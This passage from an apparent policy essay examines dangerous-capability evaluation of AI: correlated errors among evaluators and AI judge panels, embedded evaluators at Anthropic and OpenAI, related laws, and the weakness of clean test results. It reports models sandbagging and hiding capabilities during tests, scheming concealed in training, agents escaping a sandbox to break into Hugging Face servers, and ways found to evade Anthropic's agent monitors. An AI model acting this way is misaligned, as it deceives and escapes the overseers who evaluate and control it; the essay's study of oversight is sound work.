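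For example, suppose that half of all dangerous capabilities show up best in written answers and half in long practical tasks. Evaluator A misses 10% of the written kind and 70% of the practical kind, while B misses 80% of the written kind and 20% of the practical kind. Their overall sensitivities are still 60% and 50%, but only 11% of dangerous capabilities are missed by both. Together they detect 89%, slightly more than the three independent evaluators did.

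Bishop describes such failures in some early versions of two programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. One program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two were never wrong together. Different ways of scoring refusals could similarly err in opposite directions. An evaluator that counts every refusal as a failure can underrate a model that refuses a lot, while one that counts refusals as successes, as OpenAI does in its second score, will if anything overrate it.

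### The beta factor

Engineers who can't measure covariances often use a single number instead, the beta factor, which is the probability that when one component fails, others have failed too because of a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites an older study with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4.

That study looked at a system that works as long as two of its three components do, and that may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. To meet that limit, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but realistically only about 0.5% of the time once common causes were taken into account.

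The 20% blind spot in the example accounts for half of A's misses, 40% of B's and a third of C's. These shares are in the upper part of the range for hardware or slightly above it, so the assumption is pessimistic but not outlandish.

Littlewood doubted that the beta factor stays constant as components improve. More testing may remove the faults peculiar to one component and leave the common ones, so that shared failures make up a growing proportion of those that remain. He found little hard evidence either way. If evaluators behave like this, better ones will miss less overall, but a larger proportion of what they miss will be in the shared blind spot.

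### Several can still beat one

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of extra versions but don't necessarily remove it. Littlewood and colleagues note that Knight and Leveson considered every possible trio of their 27 programs, with each trio deciding by majority. On average, a trio was about ten times as reliable as a single program. Every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions.

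However, results varied a lot around these averages, and some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Bishop reports that in a later NASA experiment with 20 versions, a typical trio's failure rate was only four times lower than a typical single program's, because many versions had nearly identical faults. In a flight-control experiment with better programs and fewer common faults, the improvement was about thirteenfold.

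A fairer comparison is with a single version that gets the whole budget. Testing one program has sharply diminishing returns because the easy faults are found first, and Littlewood and colleagues think a second version may sometimes be a cheaper way to reach a given reliability. For evaluators, the comparison also depends on false alarms. In the blind-spot example, A, B and C together detect 76% of dangerous capabilities, with a false-alarm rate of 32%. If A alone could detect 76% while keeping its false-alarm rate at 5%, it would be better than the group. But A, like the group, can't get past 80% without detecting capabilities in the blind spot, and that may require an evaluator with a different method.

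### How much nine AI judges are worth

Recent evidence on correlated errors comes from language models that grade other models' output. This makes it cheap to score many answers, and researchers often use a panel of models from different companies, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel in May 2026. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

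To express this as an effective number of judges, start with the variance of the judges' average error. If *n* judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, this variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent judges. Dividing *n* by that factor gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which is the number of independent judges that would have the same variance. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so

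$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As the number of similar judges, *n*, grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven.

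Some of these shared errors may be artefacts, because Kohli deliberately included pairs that people disagreed about, and a model could be marked wrong for giving a defensible minority answer. But Kohli allowed for this disagreement when calculating what independent judges would achieve, and it explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer version of the adjustment.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem when models chose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five openly available models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, and the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

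Errors were much more correlated among stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second data set, where they were right only 71% of the time on average, the correlation was 0.60. This fits Littlewood's suspicion that improvement removes individual faults faster than shared ones, although the study doesn't identify the cause.

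Kim, Garg and colleagues reported the same pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

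### What the effective number leaves out

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On the first data set, the three frontier judges reached 93% accuracy by majority vote with an effective number of 1.4, while five openly available judges reached 70.5% with an effective number of 2.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also describe a case in which errors that were concentrated in a subgroup of judges made the majority less reliable even though the measured correlation fell.

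The effective number can also hide a blind spot. If ten evaluators like C each have a sensitivity of 40% and all miss the same 20% of dangerous capabilities, their misses have a pairwise correlation of only 0.17, so their effective number is 4. Four independent evaluators like C would detect 87% of dangerous capabilities, but these ten detect just under 80%. The effective number is an average over all cases, so it doesn't reveal the 80% ceiling, which comes entirely from the cases that every evaluator misses.

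### From AI judges to organisations

None of these studies measures how often organisations that test models miss the same capabilities. The judges within each panel answered identical questions, usually with little more than a standard prompt. Testing organisations choose their own tasks, spend days or weeks on elicitation, and employ specialists who can change their approach when a result looks odd. Their misses could be much less correlated than those of language models, though using the same tests would raise the correlation.

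The finding that the best judge did as well as the panel also applies to majority votes. Early warning usually depends on a single evaluator noticing something, and in Kohli's study at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 pairs. But nobody could have told from the votes which judge to believe. A rule that responds to any single alarm would act on the warning of a lone judge who is right, but also on the false alarms of lone judges who are wrong.

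The studies show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that errors are independent, and that unanimous agreement can mean less than it seems to. An organisation reading three reassuring reports should want to know whether the evaluators used different methods to reach their conclusions.

The results apply most directly where evaluators use language models to grade test answers. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge's own answers served as the answer key, it underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underrating a model is a worse error than overrating it. The newest model would be the most likely to be underrated, and every evaluator using a weaker judge could make the same mistake. A reliable answer key avoids this, but one may be hard to write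 for open-ended questions at the edge of what specialists know.

Measuring the correlation between real evaluators would take many models with confirmed dangerous capabilities, and every evaluator's result for each model. Comparing those results could also help estimate how much all the evaluators missed. But such models are scarce, and a capability that every evaluator missed may never enter the data. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

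### What makes misses differ

Even without a measured correlation, evaluators can still try to remove the most likely reasons for missing the same things. In software, the biggest one was the specification that all the teams shared. Bishop describes a German experiment on reactor software in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but these problems accounted for 10 of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland built a reactor protection system, and every fault found by running their programs side by side came from gaps or ambiguities in the shared requirements.

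The nearest equivalent in AI testing is the threat model, an account of who might cause harm with a model, how they would do it and which steps they would need help with. If every evaluator's threat model is a novice trying to make a known virus, they may all miss a model that helps an expert modify a virus, however carefully they design their tests. Having some evaluators write their own threat models would reduce this risk. Bishop was wary of giving software teams different specifications, because their programs might then legitimately disagree. Such disagreement matters less for evaluators, whose tests don't need to produce identical outputs.

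Evaluators who never talk will keep their methods distinct, but they won't correct each other's threat models. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 airliner partly because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Evaluators should probably share newly discovered threats and flaws in tests, but design their tasks separately.

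Using several evaluation methods helps most when they rely on different kinds of evidence. An aircraft may have instruments that estimate speed from different physical principles, so that whatever disables one is less likely to disable the others. Similarly, a written exam, an automated laboratory-planning task and a trial with human novices each provide a different kind of evidence. Two question sets that draw on the same papers provide the same kind, even if different organisations wrote them.

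In Hossain and colleagues' study of graders, the errors of frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and changing the prompt style made no consistent difference. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five openly available judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made largely different mistakes. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the best three frontier judges (91.5% versus 93.3%). Human experts are another option, particularly for answers that a model might be too weak to judge.

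The language of the test may also matter. If a model refuses a request in English but complies in another language, evaluators who all work in English would miss the same capability. However, if one set of questions were translated into ten languages, every version would leave out the same skills. Bishop found a similar pattern in software, where a team's choice of programming language had little to do with how many specification faults it shared with other teams.

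## The case for fewer evaluators with deeper access

Written exams and laboratory trials give different kinds of evidence, but both usually start from a finished model. Some people think an evaluator would learn more by seeing how the developer trained the model, how its staff use it, and what they worry about. On this view, one evaluator inside the company can detect more than several who query the finished model from outside, because some dangers don't show up in the model's answers.

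In the earlier example, three outside evaluators with a shared blind spot detected 76% of dangerous capabilities, and adding more evaluators like them could not raise that above 80%. If an inside evaluator didn't have the blind spot and detected 80% of each kind of capability, it would do slightly better alone than the three do together, and the only false alarms would be its own.

Few people can evaluate AI for dangerous capabilities, so there is a trade-off between the number of evaluators and the depth of their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue in detail for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from testing models before release, though they don't call for fewer evaluators overall. METR, which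 ran the first embedded assessments, has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026).

### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator using the same public interface as customers can check whether the safeguards stop a dangerous request and whether clever prompting gets around them. But when the model refuses, the evaluator learns little about what the model could have done.

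Testing a version without safeguards helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or just refuses to use it. The difference matters if someone later breaks the safeguards or steals the model. SecureBio needed such a version to see GPT-5.6 Sol evade DNA screening. But even without safeguards, a model can mislead evaluators by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which models hid dangerous capabilities during evaluations.

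The next level adds access to the model's internals and training checkpoints. With the internals, an evaluator can examine the calculations behind an answer, or train the model further to bring out an ability that prompting didn't. Checkpoints show how the model changed during training, which matters because scheming can increase and then become hidden once the model has learned to describe its reasoning innocuously or has stopped writing it down. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't follow such a trend or look for the training tasks that caused it. Checkpoints also let an evaluator raise an alarm before training has finished.

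Evaluators with access to a developer's live internal systems can see what its own AI agents are allowed to do and whether anyone would notice them misbehaving. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR also found that the monitors overlooked helper agents started by other agents. It described the first flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Testing the finished model would not have revealed either flaw.

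These were weaknesses in safeguards, however, and the evidence that live access helps evaluators detect dangerous capabilities is weaker. It is strongest for AI research, where the concern is that a model could greatly speed up the development of its successors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of this danger relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey of how staff used the models. An outsider with a copy of the finished model could not have reproduced the survey.

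Internal use can also reveal problems before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures, so it paused access while it built new tests. An embedded evaluator could have watched this period, which an evaluator who arrived shortly before public release would have missed.

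Deeper access might also have narrowed the gap between OpenAI's and Irregular's hacking results for Astra. An embedded evaluator could have asked for the same web access and helper agents that OpenAI gave the model. But an evaluator who uses the developer's set-up also inherits its mistakes, so both are more likely to miss the same things.

### What embedded evaluators would see and publish

Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in September 2026, after two trials. In the first, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate an incident from July. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

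That investigation was deep by the standards of outside testing, but still limited. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

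Under the proposal, embedded evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could inspect monitoring systems, training environments and internal models, interview staff, and read incident reports. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. The evaluators would begin with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models keep to their intended goals throughout training and use. The work would be continuous, because a developer's internal systems change too quickly for annual visits to be enough.

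The evaluators would report to a senior employee responsible for safety. They would take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if nothing else worked. At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report. The developer would see it first and could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions, and the developer would publish its response.

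Working on site also has a security advantage, since the developer doesn't have to send access credentials over the internet. METR's *Updates* mentions that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though the key only gave access to public models.

To reassure developers worried about their reputations, Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let developers withdraw before the findings are published. This would undermine the paper's other suggestions, because a developer would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst.

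### From promises to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

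Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but an unfavourable report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

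The negotiations that followed were harder than the public statements suggested. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

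On 15 October Anthropic announced a much stronger arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal architecture.

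METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights, while those in the bottom tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier. The approval requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's policy of not letting developers redact unfavourable findings. It also gives the outside specialist on one of the most serious dangers the weakest right to warn the public, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

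### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him. The company says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied that the dismissals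 had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with the outside researcher and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

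The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but for embedded evaluation, the effect on other staff may matter more. Much of the advantage of being inside comes from employees who mention things an evaluator wouldn't have known to ask about. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and he wants clear rules about what they may say to auditors.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

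### When access depends on the developer

Evaluators know that a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is direct evidence that dependence can affect a report without anyone censoring it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that an evaluator with access is independent only if it also controls its priorities, methods and publications and can continue its work over time.

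Publication rights reduce the problem. In an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, METR warned that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on nonpublic information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the work as robust formal oversight. METR's new contract with Anthropic gives the company no such veto, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep working with METR after a damaging report.

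Money creates a similar dependence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access and computing credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Losing a developer's goodwill would do less harm to an organisation with that much independent funding than to a consultancy that needs the next contract.

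Most evaluators don't have such donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Developers would then no longer pay their own evaluators directly, but the money would still come from the industry, and the Forum is an industry body. Anthropic has said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

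### When one evaluator is a single point of failure

An inside evaluator who detects 80% of dangerous capabilities does better than three outsiders who together detect 76%, provided the findings are reported. If the developer blocks or the evaluator withholds one finding in ten, the inside evaluator reports only 72% of dangerous capabilities, fewer than the outsiders. The true position could be worse, because a developer has the strongest motive to block the most alarming findings.

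An inside evaluator and three outside evaluators together detect about 95% of dangerous capabilities if the inside evaluator's misses are independent of the others', or 93% if one in ten inside findings is also never disclosed. Deep access is therefore most valuable as an addition to outside testing. The case for replacing outside evaluators depends on how many of them an inside team would displace.

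Six people also can't read everything a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the METR arrangement but said a team of that size cannot audit a frontier lab. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. If METR's team reports no problem in an area it had no time to examine, few others can check.

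METR's access excludes model architecture, which creates another gap. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about new designs that could make a model's reasoning harder for humans to follow. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that monitoring had become less effective but not be allowed to see why. Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, but an evaluator could need to know the architecture to judge the danger.

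### When evaluators get too close

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to trust them too easily. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, as NPR reported. In a field this small, people with the right skills and no such ties are hard to find.

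One remedy is to replace some of the team every year or two. This would limit how attached its members became to their hosts, but newcomers would have to learn the internal systems, and that knowledge is the reason for embedding anyone. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose them for moves between companies and auditors, which would protect independence too. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

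Some measures that protect trade secrets could make detection worse. The companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded teams, which could discourage staff from speaking candidly. They have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. That would prevent leaks but make it harder for anyone to notice the same weakness at two companies.

### What the law requires

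A legal duty to grant access would make evaluators depend less on developers' goodwill. The laws passed so far only partly achieve this, and several apply to evaluators rather than developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American laws. An independent verification organisation is a body that a government licenses to check whether AI systems meet set criteria.

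| Measure | What it asks for | When | Must a developer accept outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluation by qualified independent outsiders | The AI Act duties behind it began in August 2025 | Only if it has signed the code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | From 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | State designation of verification organisations | By 2028 | No |
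| California AB 1405 | State registration of AI auditors | By 2029 | No |
| White House accord | Work with an external auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026 | No, the commitment is voluntary |

The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests of dangerous capabilities, but developers choose whether to sign it. Illinois's law is mandatory, but its audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer could pass without the auditor running any capability test.

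California's governor signed both of the state's bills in September 2026. They may make it easier to identify qualified evaluators, but they don't give evaluators access to models. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. The most demanding proposal is the federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

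Executives of six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could satisfy it by hiring an evaluator with little access and no right to publish. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators who work on developers' terms may end up serving developers' purposes. They want public rules to determine what evaluators may see, and a funding system that separates payers from evaluators.

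## The case against relying on test results for early warning

An embedded evaluator with all the access it wants can still find nothing. Some people think null results, even from many evaluators, are weak evidence that a rare danger is absent. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 500 attempts will probably miss it, so a clean result is likely whether or not the danger exists. People who hold this view would keep testing, but they wouldn't let a developer go ahead just because nobody had raised an alarm.

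### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, and it compares two hypotheses about how often they would succeed. Under the elevated-risk hypothesis, a proportion $p_u$ of prompts produces harmful output. Under the acceptable-risk hypothesis, a smaller proportion $p_s$ does. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

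$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The likelihood ratio of a clean test result is the probability of that result if risk is elevated, divided by its probability if risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that risk is acceptable.

Take 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Suppose the harm rate is 0.001 if risk is elevated and 0.0005 if it is acceptable. A clean result then has a probability of 59% in the first case and 77% in the second, so

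$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A developer who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should still put the chance of elevated risk at 44%.

If the elevated harm rate is instead 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same clean result has a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the chance of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising. The acceptable rate is half the elevated rate throughout the table.

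| Elevated harm rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Chance of elevated risk, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, and the last row requires more. Adding evaluators helps only as much as adding prompts would. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, ten evaluators with 520 fresh prompts each would lower the ratio from 0.97 to 0.77. Even this improvement assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. With 25 similar prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

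The weakness comes partly from comparing two hypotheses that are so close. If the alternative to a harm rate of 0.001 is a model that never produces harm, the ratio is 0.59, which lowers the chance of elevated risk from 50% to 37%. The harm rates are also assumptions, because developers have published few estimates. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons help is rare enough to be untestable.

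A model's harm rate depends on its willingness to help as well as its ability. On ability alone, Kaur goes too far in arguing that a null result barely distinguishes a capable model from an incapable one, however many prompts it covers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of failing 5,000 times in a row.

A clean test result is also no evidence about real use unless the test resembles real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 queries from ordinary users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Attackers' queries might be closer to the benchmarks, but there is no large public collection of them to check.

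It would help if evaluators labelled their weak null results. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which is about content moderation, recommends three categories ("finding", "no finding" and "uninformative") and fixing the boundary between the last two before extracting the data. Under that scheme, 520 prompts with no harmful responses might count as "no finding" for a harm rate of 1%, but would be "uninformative" for a rate of 0.01%.

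### Sharper tests

Running more prompts is an expensive way to strengthen a null result. It is usually more efficient to find a procedure that nearly always succeeds on dangerous models and rarely on safe ones. If a procedure has sensitivity $q_1$ and false-alarm rate $q_0$, a null result has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If an expert campaign has a $q_1$ of 0.9 and a $q_0$ of 0.1, one null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. In the example with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio.

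A high success rate is not enough, though. If $q_0$ were 0.85, the ratio would be only 0.67, and if it were 0.9, a null result would be worthless. Values of $q_0$ this high could occur if graders counted textbook facts as dangerous help, because safe models would then fail the test almost as often as dangerous ones. All these values are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real procedure.

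An expert campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. Evaluators also need to know $q_1$, which they can measure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a procedure that works on the positive control could fail on the model being evaluated.

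Another approach is to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs without waiting for them to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. Five fairly small open models were given 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

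To avoid so much sampling, they altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then sampled *k* answers from the altered version and corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. An answer that the alteration made 100 times as likely therefore counts for a hundredth as much. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

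This weakens the claim that rare harms cannot be measured. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk only for requests that someone has thought of. Even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) projects how risk grows when a model receives up to 1,000 times as many queries as in testing, but does not study what happens when users ask different kinds of questions from testers.

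### Lower bounds and precursors

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. The highest capability evaluators elicit is a lower bound on what the model can do. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better scaffolding from Project Naptime, a Google security project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit, because someone may later build better tools, train the model further, or supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

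Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the problem is less serious for misuse than for models that act on their own. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find, and they can use versions of the model that attackers can't get. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model, and a government with its own specialists might outdo them even if they keep it. But a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that no human had elicited.

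Early warning also requires evaluators to anticipate capabilities that models don't have yet. To do this, developers test for precursors, which are easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if measurable precursors exist and appear early enough for someone to react. If the dangerous capability follows its precursor sooner than expected, a model could gain it between two scheduled tests. If one advance produces both at the same time, testing more often won't provide any warning.

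Barnett and Thiergart call these assumptions unjustified, but they don't give an example of a dangerous capability that arrived without a precursor. Their objection about upper bounds also sets a higher standard than a developer needs. No test can prove that a capability is absent, but a negative result from a sensitive enough test can show that it is improbable. It is hard to know how sensitive a test is to a capability that no model has ever shown, because evaluators have no natural positive control. They could train a model to have the capability, but it might be easier to elicit from that model than from one that acquired it by accident.

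Evidence since December 2024 is mixed. Hidden capability is still a problem, as AISI's scores for Mythos Preview were still rising when testing reached its computation limit. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI began treating a model as High in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the view that lower thresholds can give early warning of higher ones.

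Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and a large laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the question.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

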